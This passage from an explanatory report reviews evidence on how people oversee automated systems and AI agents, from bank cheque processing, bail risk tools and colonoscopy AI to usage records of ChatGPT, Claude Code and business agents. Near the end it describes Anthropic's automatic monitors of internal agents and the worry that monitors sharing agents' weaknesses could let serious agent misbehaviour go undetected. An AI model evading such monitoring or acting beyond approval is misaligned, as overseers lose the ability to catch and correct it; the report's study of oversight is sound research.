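In Yan's study, the screen showed the evidence in plain words, including the amount of money or the recipient of a message. People who approved an action they did not want had either not read the request carefully or not compared it with the task. On the manipulative websites, much of the evidence was also visible, but people were looking elsewhere. These are mostly failures of attention, so breaks, planted errors and fewer requests might reduce them, although the automatic routing in Yan's study shows that fewer requests may not be enough.

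The programmers had stopped at the required checks in only 6 of the 43 cases where a silent defect remained. In 28 cases they checked further but did not produce evidence that would have shown the defect, and in 5 they had the evidence but misread it. The people who judged Magentic-UI's answers often checked sums, or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors in parts that were harder to check. Telling them to pay more attention might only have led to more of the same checks. They needed to know what could be wrong with each answer and where to find out.

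The two kinds of failure can overlap. A programmer who asks the agent to "check the code" may not know what else to do, or may know but not think it worth the effort. The second-round improvement could come from better ideas about what to test, more effort, or both.

It matters to employers which kind of failure is more common, because the remedies differ. A break would not help the factory's clerk if she read every invoice carefully but did not know to phone the number already on file when an invoice listed a new bank account. She would need to learn this, or to use a system that blocked payment until someone had recorded the call.

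This suggests that better tools can preserve some oversight, and that a tool is more likely to help if it tests the agent's work than if it summarizes the agent's own account. The failed checks in the programming study alerted people because they tested the code itself, whereas the ticks in the new Magentic-UI display repeated what the agent had recorded. Dissanayake and colleagues propose that a tool could also tell the supervisor what a passed check does not cover, but they have not tested this.

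Knowing what to test is also the kind of skill that Bainbridge expected people to lose. Python skill correlated with finding defects, but experience with agents did not, so practice at supervising may be a poor substitute for practice at programming. None of these experiments followed participants long enough to show whether they get worse at knowing what to test. An employer could find out by randomly assigning programmers to spend six months supervising agents, writing code themselves, or alternating between the two, and then asking all of them to find silent defects in the same code. If those who alternated found as many defects as those who only wrote code, rotation would be a fairly cheap remedy.

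## Field studies of rule-based software and predictive models at work

Few employers would run a six-month experiment like that on their own staff. But many have used rule-based software and predictive models for years, and researchers have studied how these systems affected people's decisions. In most of these field studies nobody introduced the system at random, so the researchers had to find other ways to separate its effects from those of other changes.

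### Two floors of a bank

In 1994, one of the 20 largest banks in the United States began photographing cheques and using software to read the amounts. In *Upstairs, Downstairs*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) studied the two departments this affected. They interviewed clerks and managers over 15 months, watched them work, and used the bank's records of staffing and pay.

The downstairs department processed deposits. Before 1994, one operator took a shop's bundle of cheques, removed the staples, typed in each amount, added them up and looked for the mistake if the total did not match the deposit slip. The software took over typing the amounts it could read, about 57% of cheques by 1999. On the equipment vendor's advice, managers split the remaining work into three jobs: preparing the paper, typing the amounts the software could not read, and finding out why a deposit did not balance. The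 bank needed 67 people per million cheques before the change and 53 after. The operators had earned about $10 an hour. The people who removed staples now earned $9.51, those who balanced deposits $11, and the fastest typists $13.50.

As with the factory's fraud threshold, someone had to decide how readily to accept the software's reading. The bank weighed the cost of correcting misread amounts later against the cost of having people type in amounts the software had read correctly.

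About 3% of cheques went upstairs because they needed individual attention, for example because the account was overdrawn or the customer had asked the bank to stop the payment. Each clerk handled one type of problem, and a cheque could pass through three or four levels before it reached someone with the authority to decide. No single clerk saw the whole account, so the bank could wrongly charge a customer who stopped a cheque both a stop-payment fee and an overdraft fee.

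Before the cheque images were available, managers prepared for them by asking the clerks what they would change and then making each clerk responsible for every kind of problem on a group of accounts. The number of people needed for 65,000 problem cheques a day fell from 650 to 530, and then to 470 once clerks no longer had to search through boxes of paper. Two-thirds of the saving therefore came from changing which decisions each clerk made. Pay rose, and managers began to recruit university graduates.

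So the same technology led to narrower jobs on one floor and broader ones on the other. It determined which tasks disappeared, but managers chose how to divide the remaining decisions. Some other banks with cheque images kept the equivalent of the upstairs jobs narrow. A study of one bank can't show which arrangement is usually better, or how much pay would have risen anyway.

### Grants and fines without caseworkers

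The bank's clerks still decided the difficult cases, but in some public agencies the people who design the software also decide which cases count as difficult. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how this happened with student grants and traffic fines in the Netherlands.

Grant officials used to judge for themselves whether a student was gifted and poor enough. This left room for both kindness and prejudice. Some officials telephoned students to ask how they were getting on. But officials might also give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car might decide that he could pay for his own education. From the mid-1960s, computers took over more and more of the assessment, and by the early 1980s officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. A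 1986 law then set out the assessment in detail. Clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person looked at an application only if the student formally objected. Later, students began to enter the data in place of the clerks.

Traffic fines changed faster. Until 1990, a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce the fine, and a judge could consider the circumstances. Under the new system, a camera photographs the number plate and a computer sends out a fixed fine. A prosecutor looks at the case only if the driver appeals. Under the new law, prosecutors could no longer reduce a fine because a road sign was missing.

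Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion moved to the system designers, lawyers and IT specialists who turn the law into code. They decide what a vague term means and which other agencies' data to use. For example, the designers of the grant system translated the rules on travel expenses in a way that a court later rejected. If an official misreads a rule, the mistake affects the students on his own list, but a misreading in the code affects every student the rule covers. On the other hand, the software's decisions can't depend on who arrived by car. Bovens and Zouridis accept that automation leaves much less room for arbitrary decisions, but they worry about who checks the designers.

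The study describes how decisions were made but does not measure how many were right before and after automation. Its argument covers only large agencies that handle thousands of cases under detailed laws. Such laws are easier to program than laws that tell an official to weigh several interests. The study leaves open whether teaching, nursing or policing could change in the same way.

When a person reviews a decision only after someone objects, the agency also learns less about its mistakes. Students who receive too much have little reason to object, and those who receive too little may not understand the calculation well enough to notice. So a low number of objections is weak evidence that the code is correct.

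### Managers who overruled a hiring test

When an employer introduces a predictive model, a person often still makes the final decision in each case and can override the model. The outcomes of these overrides don't reliably show whether they help, because the company never learns how long the applicants it rejected would have stayed (the selective labels problem). If managers hire low-scoring applicants only when they are impressive in person, those employees may do as well as high scorers, even though the score is accurate for applicants in general.

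*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2017) studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire, and a model trained on past employees' results rated them green, yellow or red. Managers could still hire whomever they liked. Staff turnover was expensive for these companies because new employees spent several weeks in paid training, and half of those who left did so within 99 days.

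The companies introduced the test at different times in different places, so places that already had it could be compared with places that did not yet. Employees hired with the test stayed about 25% longer. The next question was whether managers improved on the test by overruling it.

Hoffman and colleagues count one exception for each better-rated applicant who goes unhired when a manager hires someone rated lower, then divide the total by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made. If five green and five lower-rated yellow applicants compete for two jobs and the manager hires one of each, the yellow hire passes over four greens, which makes four exceptions. Hiring two yellows over all five greens would have made ten, so the exception rate is 40%. On average, managers made 22% of the possible exceptions, which does not mean that 22% of the people hired were exceptions.

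To get around the missing outcomes, Hoffman and colleagues compared managers instead of applicants. Among managers at the same location, those who overruled the test more often had employees who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher went with employees staying 6% to 7% less time. If managers were overruling the test because they had noticed something it missed, those who did so more often should have had employees who stayed longer.

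A more direct check compares applicants whom managers passed over one month but hired later with the applicants chosen ahead of them. Among those passed over for a red applicant, greens stayed about 14% longer than the red and yellows about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer, but that figure is too uncertain to rely on.

The main weakness is that the data do not include job offers. If every green applicant turns a job down and the manager then hires a yellow one, the hire looks like an exception. The result held in months with at least as many green applicants as jobs, when this is less likely. Managers might also have preferred people who would leave sooner but work faster, but there was no sign of this among the quarter of employees with data on hourly output.

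The comparison shows that managers who often overruled the test did so too much on average, but a manager who makes a few well-chosen exceptions might still do better than the test alone. The managers in the study had little opportunity to learn which of their exceptions worked, since they generally did not supervise the people they hired.

### Judges who overrode a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, were able to look for judges who override a risk tool well. They studied 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. As in Dane County, the tool gave judges a score and a recommendation that they could ignore. Here the recommendation was whether to release or detain each person until trial. By law, the judges' only aim was to release most people while preventing misconduct, defined as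 missing a court date or being arrested again.

Judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They released 54% of the people the tool recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

A judge who releases more people than the tool recommends will usually see more misconduct, but this may only mean that she is more willing to take risks. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, they compare her results with what would happen if the 80% with the lowest scores were released. But some of those people were in jail, so nobody knows what they would have done if released.

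The court's method of assigning judges helps fill this gap. A person's judge depended on the shift, and assignment within a shift was close to random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar people. Suppose that, among people with scores up to a certain level, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 14% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it in 16%. Extending this trend to 100% gives 18%, an estimate of the misconduct rate if judges released everyone with those scores. Repeating this for different score levels gives a figure to compare with each judge's record.

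The estimate assumes that the line continues in the same way, but several ways of drawing it gave similar results. Without the random assignment, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes the best or the worst about everyone in jail.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the tool. Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher on average than if the tool had chosen the same number of people to release. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override. In the Dane County trial, by contrast, judges imposed unnecessary cash bail less often than they would have by following the recommendations. The two results are compatible because the trial did not hold the release rate fixed, and a tool that recommends bail more often will also recommend it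 unnecessarily more often.

The remaining 10% of judges beat the tool. They were about as experienced as the others, had similar politics, released similar shares of people and overrode the tool about as often. They also used the facts in the score in much the same way. They seem to have done better because of how they used information the tool didn't use, such as a description of the charges or a court officer's note that the person might be a threat to someone.

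| | Judges who beat the tool | Other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier career in law enforcement | Much less common | More common |
| Facts outside the score | Tended to pick out the useful ones | Gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, too little to warnings of danger |
| Conditions for release | More often treatment or counselling | More often money |
| After a case in which someone on release was arrested for a serious violent crime | Reacted less | Detained more low-risk people |
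| What they said mattered when setting money bail | Mental health, drug use, finances | Race and other demographic factors, far more than the better judges did |

These explanations are more tentative than the main result. It would also be hard to let only the good judges override, because most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching other judges to consider what the best ones do, such as whether a person can afford bail. Judges in this city usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, so giving them more time and better information might improve their overrides.

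### How a recommendation changes a decision

Once the grant software was in place, officials could treat two students with the same data differently only if one of the students objected. The judges kept that power in every case, but the recommendation affected how they used it. In the mid-Atlantic city, the share of people released fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the advice changed from release to detain.

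Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separates the effect of the advice from that of the prediction by studying bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, an article about this research, stresses that judges changed their decisions even though the predictions stayed the same. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the person who makes it. For example, a judge who releases someone on the tool's advice may expect less blame if that person commits a crime.

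Judges' behavior around elections is another sign that blame matters. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a tool's advice to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal shortly afterwards. The tool was the same throughout, so public pressure made the judges follow it more. Their decisions didn't get noticeably better, since misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

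However, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from studies of courts that risk tools have had modest effects at most. The overall effect can be modest even if advice strongly influences borderline cases, because most cases may not be borderline. Most tools in use also rely on older statistical methods rather than machine learning, and judges may have good reason to doubt them.

Even a tool that changes few decisions provides a benchmark for each one. Before the hiring test, the companies could not have identified the managers who made unusual choices.

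### Doctors when the AI is off

A predictive model may also change how people work when they are not using it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the centres used it only on some days.

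Researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The fall of 6 percentage points has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. The 19 doctors were very experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and most of them found adenomas less often after AI was introduced.

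Patients in the later group were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%, compared with 27% in the raw figures. Other differences between the groups may remain, since the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. There was also no centre without AI for comparison, so it is unclear whether something else changed that winter.

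Detection rates also involve a missing outcome, because nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors overlooked. Budzyń and colleagues have to assume that, after adjustment, the later patients had as many adenomas as the earlier ones. Zhou (2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist, says in the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that it is unclear whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to an examination without AI. The study also does not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths. If they withdrew it faster that winter, they would have found fewer.

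In an interview in The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk said that the fall in several centres and among most doctors pointed to a real change in behaviour. That is plausible, but a change in behaviour is not necessarily a loss of skill. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built over an average of nearly 28 years. A doctor used to waiting for a mark on the screen may search less actively on days without AI. Zhou mentions an experiment that fits this explanation, in which doctors' eyes moved less across the image when AI was on.

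The evidence is mixed. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different study of AI in colonoscopy, calls that study's findings reassuring. Even in the Polish study, the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination, though these were too rare for the study to detect a modest change.

If the effect is real, the trials in which AI raised detection rates may also have overstated its benefit. Budzyń and colleagues cite an average gain of 8.1 percentage points across 20 such trials. Doctors in the comparison groups who were already used to AI may have been finding fewer adenomas without it than they once did. Zhou considers this hard to judge without checking, trial by trial, whether the doctors working without AI had used it before.

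## Usage records of AI assistants and agents

The Polish researchers could compare doctors' results because the centres kept records of each examination. For generative AI and agents, the companies that sell the systems hold the largest records of everyday use. These records cover far more people than any experiment. They contain what people typed and what the system did, but seldom whether the result was right or what anyone did with it. To protect privacy, the companies usually have a language model read the conversations and sort them into categories, and researchers see only the totals. The findings therefore depend on how researchers define the categories and how reliably the model applies them.

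### Asking for advice or for finished work

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorts messages to OpenAI's ChatGPT by what the user wanted back. A message is "Asking" if the user wants information or advice, such as what to look for in a health plan, and "Doing" if the user wants ChatGPT to produce something, such as an email, a table or code. "Expressing" messages share a view or feeling and request nothing.

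When the factory's clerk asks an AI assistant how to tell whether a supplier's new bank account is genuine, she still has to choose what to do and do it. If she asks it to write an email to the supplier, she also hands over part of the work.

The sample contained one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025.

| | Asking | Doing | Expressing |
|---|---|---|---|
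| All messages | 49% | 40% | 11% |
| Work-related messages | 35% | 56% | 9% |

At work, people asked for a finished product more often than for advice. Writing requests in the Doing category made up nearly 35% of work-related messages. But about two-thirds of all writing requests, at work and elsewhere, were to edit, translate or otherwise rework text the user had supplied, so the user had already made many of the decisions about content.

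Asking and Doing each made up about 46% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024. By late June 2025, Asking had risen to 51.6% and Doing had fallen to 34.6%. Over almost the same period, work-related messages fell from 47% to 27% of the total. Because people ask for finished products less often outside work, that shift alone would have lowered the Doing share by about 5 of the 11 percentage points. The decline in Doing therefore doesn't show that employees were taking work back from ChatGPT.

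Chatterji and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT probably makes workers more productive by supporting their decisions. The categories fit this view but can't test it, because they record what people requested and not how they used the answer. A manager who asks which of two suppliers to choose and follows the answer gives up more of the decision than one who requests a draft and rewrites it. The sample also excludes employees who use ChatGPT through a business plan their company pays for.

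### Delegated and collaborative conversations

Anthropic's *Economic Index*, a series of reports on the use of its Claude models, sorts conversations by how the user and Claude work together. In the June edition (Anthropic, 2026), a conversation is "automated" if Claude completes a task with little or no input from the user. Some automated conversations are "directive", such as a request to translate a document. Others are feedback loops, such as when a user asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. In "augmented" conversations, the two collaborate more closely, and Claude adds to what the user can do.

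The label "automated" can be misleading for feedback loops, because the user hands over most of the execution but still verifies the work, reading each version and deciding whether it is good enough.

People appeared to delegate more and more in 2025, as the share of directive conversations rose from 27% to 39% between two editions of the index and automated conversations overtook augmented ones. Augmented conversations were more common again in November 2025, when Anthropic classed 52% of conversations on Claude.ai as augmented and 45% as automated, compared with 47% and 49% in the previous edition. Anthropic (2026) reports another slight rise in augmentation in February 2026. The company had added features in the meantime, such as creating files and remembering earlier conversations, which may have encouraged people to collaborate. Automated use remained dominant among businesses that connect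 their own software to Claude, according to Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Anthropic Economic Index Report*.

The June edition adds a 1-to-5 scale for how much Claude decides by itself. Translation scores low because the original text largely determines the answer, while building a website scores high because there are many ways to do it. Anthropic compared conversations in its chat app and in Cowork, its agent for general office work, with sessions in Claude Code, its agent for programming. For 26 of 31 kinds of output, Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code. The average difference was 0.37 points, and about two-thirds of it arose because people delegated more of the same kind of task. A blog post took a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, compared with one prompt in Claude Code.

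Part of the gap remained when the same model did the work, which supports Feng and colleagues' argument that autonomy is partly a design choice. However, people who want to hand over a whole task may also be more likely to choose Claude Code.

When Claude did more work, users sometimes did more too. Anthropic matched work conversations to the occupations whose workers usually do such tasks. In the best-paid third, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn as in the worst-paid third, and users took 1.53 times as many turns.

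### Planning and execution in coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures who made which decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions, classified each as planning or execution, and attributed each to the user or to Claude. Execution decisions include which files to change and which commands to run.

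On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A person's share of all decisions also depends on how many there were of each kind. In a session with 10 planning and 40 execution decisions, a person with these shares would make 15 of the 50 decisions (7 + 8), or 30%. With 10 of each, the person would make 9 of the 20, or 45%.

The count also gives every decision the same weight. Suppose the clerk asks Claude Code for a program that lists all invoices with a new bank account. She decides that the list should cover the past year, and Claude decides how the program compares account numbers. Claude's choice is an execution decision, but if the program treats the same number with and without spaces as two accounts, the list will fill with false alarms. So when people decide what to build and the agent decides how, the agent can still be left with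 important choices.

Some decisions are hard to attribute. If Claude suggests three approaches and the user picks the second, both have contributed, but the model has to attribute the decision to one of them. It can also miss choices that neither of them mentioned, such as leaving a whole category of invoices out of the program.

A typical session had about four turns, each made up of a user's prompt and the work that followed. One prompt led to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. Claude took about eight actions per prompt even when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

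All these sessions were interactive, with a person writing prompts as the work went on. Anthropic excluded sessions that run without a person, although they make up a substantial share of Claude Code's activity. Including them would probably have reduced people's share of the decisions.

Over the seven months, fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of sessions, while operating software, which includes installing and running it, rose from 14% to 21%. A mistake made while operating software can affect customers immediately, unlike a mistake in a draft program that nobody uses yet, so two sessions with the same split of decisions may need very different amounts of checking.

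### What expertise adds

In the same records, people who know more about a task appear to delegate more of it. Claude rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked it to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. The rating is for expertise in the task, not in programming generally, so an accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping program must follow and notices when it gets an unusual case wrong.

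A typical prompt led the agent to take about five actions and produce 600 words of output in novices' sessions, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in experts' sessions. Experts can probably leave more to the agent because they specify more in advance and can tell whether the result is right.

Experts' sessions also succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if a model judged that the user had achieved their aim and there was firm evidence, such as passed tests or the user's confirmation. Novices met this standard in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code in 19% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough to get most of the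 benefit.

These comparisons adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value, its subject, the month and whether the user had a software job. They can't fully separate expertise from success, because the model inferred both from the same conversation. A user who asks Claude to run tests looks more expert, and the tests also provide the evidence for a verified success. A user whose session is going badly may look less expert than she is.

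Occupation made less difference. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those by people in software jobs had a verified success, compared with 29% of those by people in other jobs. This is compatible with the laboratory test in which better Python programmers found more silent defects, because Anthropic's records can count a session as a success even if the code has a silent defect. Such code passes its tests, and a user who doesn't notice the defect may well confirm that it works.

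### Do experienced users still supervise?

Claude Code asks permission before each action unless the user turns on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, versus 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

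Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. In factory terms, users move from approval to monitoring as they gain experience.

The figures are compatible with this, but other explanations are possible. The rate is per turn, and long turns give people more to interrupt. If experienced users' turns contained twice as many actions, interrupting 9% of them would mean slightly fewer interruptions per action than less experienced users' 5%. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. The two trends also combine everyone at a given level of experience, so it's unclear whether the people who approve everything automatically are the same ones who interrupt.

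The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the data on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Some of the difference may therefore come from comparing heavy users with everyone else, rather than from what each person learned over time.

Claude classified the reasons people interrupted it. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14% because the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step personally. If these proportions were the same at every level of experience, beginners interrupted to correct Claude or add context in about 1.6% of turns, and experienced users in about 2.9%.

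Some experienced users still step in to correct the agent, but this does not show how many of its mistakes they catch. To measure that, Anthropic would need to know how many harmful or mistaken actions went ahead without an interruption. It would also need to count the actions that beginners refused when Claude asked for permission, because refusing an action is also a form of supervision.

Short turns are also easier to monitor than long ones. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a user could watch all of it or read the result right afterwards. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Few people are likely to watch an agent closely for that long, and the average interruption rate is a poor guide to what happens in such rare turns.

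Sometimes the agent decides when a person steps in. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. The user still makes the planning decision, but the agent chooses which decisions to raise, and an agent that is wrongly confident won't ask. Anthropic notes that Claude may also ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

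### Agents that businesses build

Many companies build their own agents that use Claude through an API, an interface between programs. Anthropic studied a random sample of nearly a million of these agents' tool calls, which are single actions such as opening a file or sending a message. Claude classified 73% of them as having some human involvement. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

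People may be less involved in difficult tasks because those tasks have more steps, and approving them all takes longer. The true shares with human involvement are probably lower than measured, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes detected a person who wasn't there, for instance when an agent was analysing a message that a person had written. When Claude found that no person was involved, it was nearly always right. However, Anthropic can't see a review that takes place later in a customer's own systems. If a company had an employee read every letter its agent drafts, the tool calls would contain no sign of it.

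Claude classified only 0.8% of the actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This figure can understate the risk, because most actions in any job are small preparatory steps. If the factory's agent makes 99 searches in its records and then one payment that the bank can't recover, only 1% of its actions are irreversible, but the payment carries nearly all the risk. The share of irreversible actions that a person approved first would be a more useful figure.

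Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, compare versions and undo changes, so they can let an agent go further before they check. Anthropic warns that the move from approval to monitoring may be slower, or take another form, where checking a result requires as much expertise as producing it.

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners who build agents in many industries, including banking, health care and corporate services, for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026). Of those surveyed, 86 described an agent that already had users, in full operation or in a pilot. Of the 60 who answered a question about how many steps their agent took before a person intervened, 68% said fewer than ten and 47% said fewer than five.

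Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed used fixed workflows, in which developers set the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. The agent decides how to do each task but can't skip one or add another. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and then only in an isolated test environment with strict automatic checks.

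Some teams also limited what the agent could do at the end of its task. One agent investigates software failures and writes reports for engineers, but has no permission to change the running system. Another suggests a fix, and an engineer decides whether to carry it out. Two teams had a language model rate its confidence in each answer, then sent the low-confidence answers to an expert, along with a random sample of the others. This works like the factory's fraud threshold, except that the random sample also lets the teams find errors in answers the model rated above the threshold.

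These agents seem to take far fewer steps without human input than Claude Code, which averages ten actions per prompt and sometimes takes more than 100. The two counts may not be comparable, since one practitioner's "step" could include several of Anthropic's "actions". But the difference makes sense, because a programmer often learns within minutes that code fails, while the team behind the insurance agent may learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval is delayed or money is lost. People in that setting have more reason to set the plan beforehand and check the agent's work often.

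The survey can't show how common such limits are among all agents. With only 60 answers, the 68% would have a margin of error of about 12 points even if the sample were random, and Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through their professional networks and events about agents. They recommend treating the results as evidence of how practitioners approach the problem rather than as fixed estimates. The answers date from 2025, and developers may have since loosened the limits as models became more reliable.

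### Longer tasks and several agents at once

Newer figures from OpenAI suggest that people have begun to hand over longer pieces of work. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that in a sample of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, about 81% had made at least one request for work that would take an experienced person more than half an hour, and 26% had made one for work of more than eight hours. A model estimated these times. One long request was enough for a user to be counted, so the figures don't show what share of requests were long.

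According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, the agent Codex generated 64% of the combined output tokens of Codex and ChatGPT in business accounts in June 2026. This share is a poor measure of who decides, because an agent can write thousands of tokens while carrying out one human instruction.

OpenAI reports that the top 1% of daily Codex users within the company regularly had several agents working at once, for a combined total of more than 60 hours a day. Someone who worked an eight-hour day would have more than seven and a half hours of agent work to oversee for every hour of their own. They could not watch it all as it happened, so they must have relied on summaries, tests, finished results or other software.

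OpenAI's employees are not typical Codex users, since they have easy access to the tool and know it well. The Next Web points out that all the statistics in OpenAI's study of Codex come from the company itself, which has a financial interest in promoting the tool. OpenAI therefore has a reason to emphasise growth. The counts may still be correct, but outsiders can't check them without the same records.

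### Research led by Claude

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies publish how much of their research AI performs. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "led" refers to AL4 on the scale Anthropic used. The scale, from the research organisation Epoch AI, runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3, AI collaborates and can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so at least 64% was at AL3. None was at AL5, where AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop,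 test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

A piece of work at AL4 can therefore still begin with a person's choice of what to investigate. The 26% is work in which people have mostly stopped directing individual steps. It isn't comparable with the 80% of execution decisions that Claude made in coding sessions, because it is a share of whole pieces of work rather than of decisions within a session.

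Anthropic produced the estimate by having its own models rate internal work records, including Slack messages. If employees discuss a problem in person and then post only Claude's results, the records will understate the employees' contribution. The percentage also depends on how one divides a research project into pieces and how much each piece counts. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk in having AI evaluate work done by AI. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is large enough that some real increase seems likely, provided that Anthropic rated both months in the same way, but the exact level is much less certain.

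Independent evaluators can help, but only if they can publish what they see. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors. METR also reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore lack most of the material they would need to judge METR's conclusions.

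At this scale, Anthropic relies heavily on other software to oversee agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it went ahead and blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards. According to Mint, it flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review and passed about 50 of the most serious cases to people.

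That is roughly one case for every 4.5 million decisions. Whether 50 is enough depends on what the monitors miss. A low number of blocked actions could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitors rarely detect it. If the monitors share the agents' weaknesses, as Catalini and colleagues fear, the most serious mistakes might never reach a person.

People also check work outside the 50 cases. Employees give the agents their tasks, read results and review code before using it. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If so, much of the human checking happens after the agent has finished, and a count of prompts, approvals and interruptions would miss it. A bottleneck also pressures reviewers to read faster or to let AI do more of the reviewing.

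## Surveys and interviews about handing work to AI

Usage records don't show what people wanted from handing work to AI or how carefully they read a result before using it. Researchers have to ask people or watch them work to learn this, and people's answers depend a good deal on how researchers ask.

### How much of a task people would hand over

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 adults in the United States who had used AI. They wrote 45 scenarios from nine areas of work and everyday life, such as booking travel, adjusting the heating and coping with distress. Each person judged one randomly chosen scenario from each area.

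People rated separately how much of the task they would want an AI system to do, how much they would need to work with it, and how far it should take the lead. The three ratings can differ. The factory's clerk might want an agent to do nearly all the work of querying a supplier, but still want to work closely with it and decide herself what to ask.

If an AI could do a whole task, people would want it to do everything in 15% of cases and nothing in 16%. They would hand over the most work in travel and communication and the least in mental health, where 32% of the answers were "none". People were divided on personal finance, where 19% wanted no AI and 17% wanted it to do everything. People who trusted the AI more wanted it to do more. After adjusting for trust and other factors, Wheeler and colleagues found that people who thought a task needed close collaboration did not want the AI to do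 less of it.

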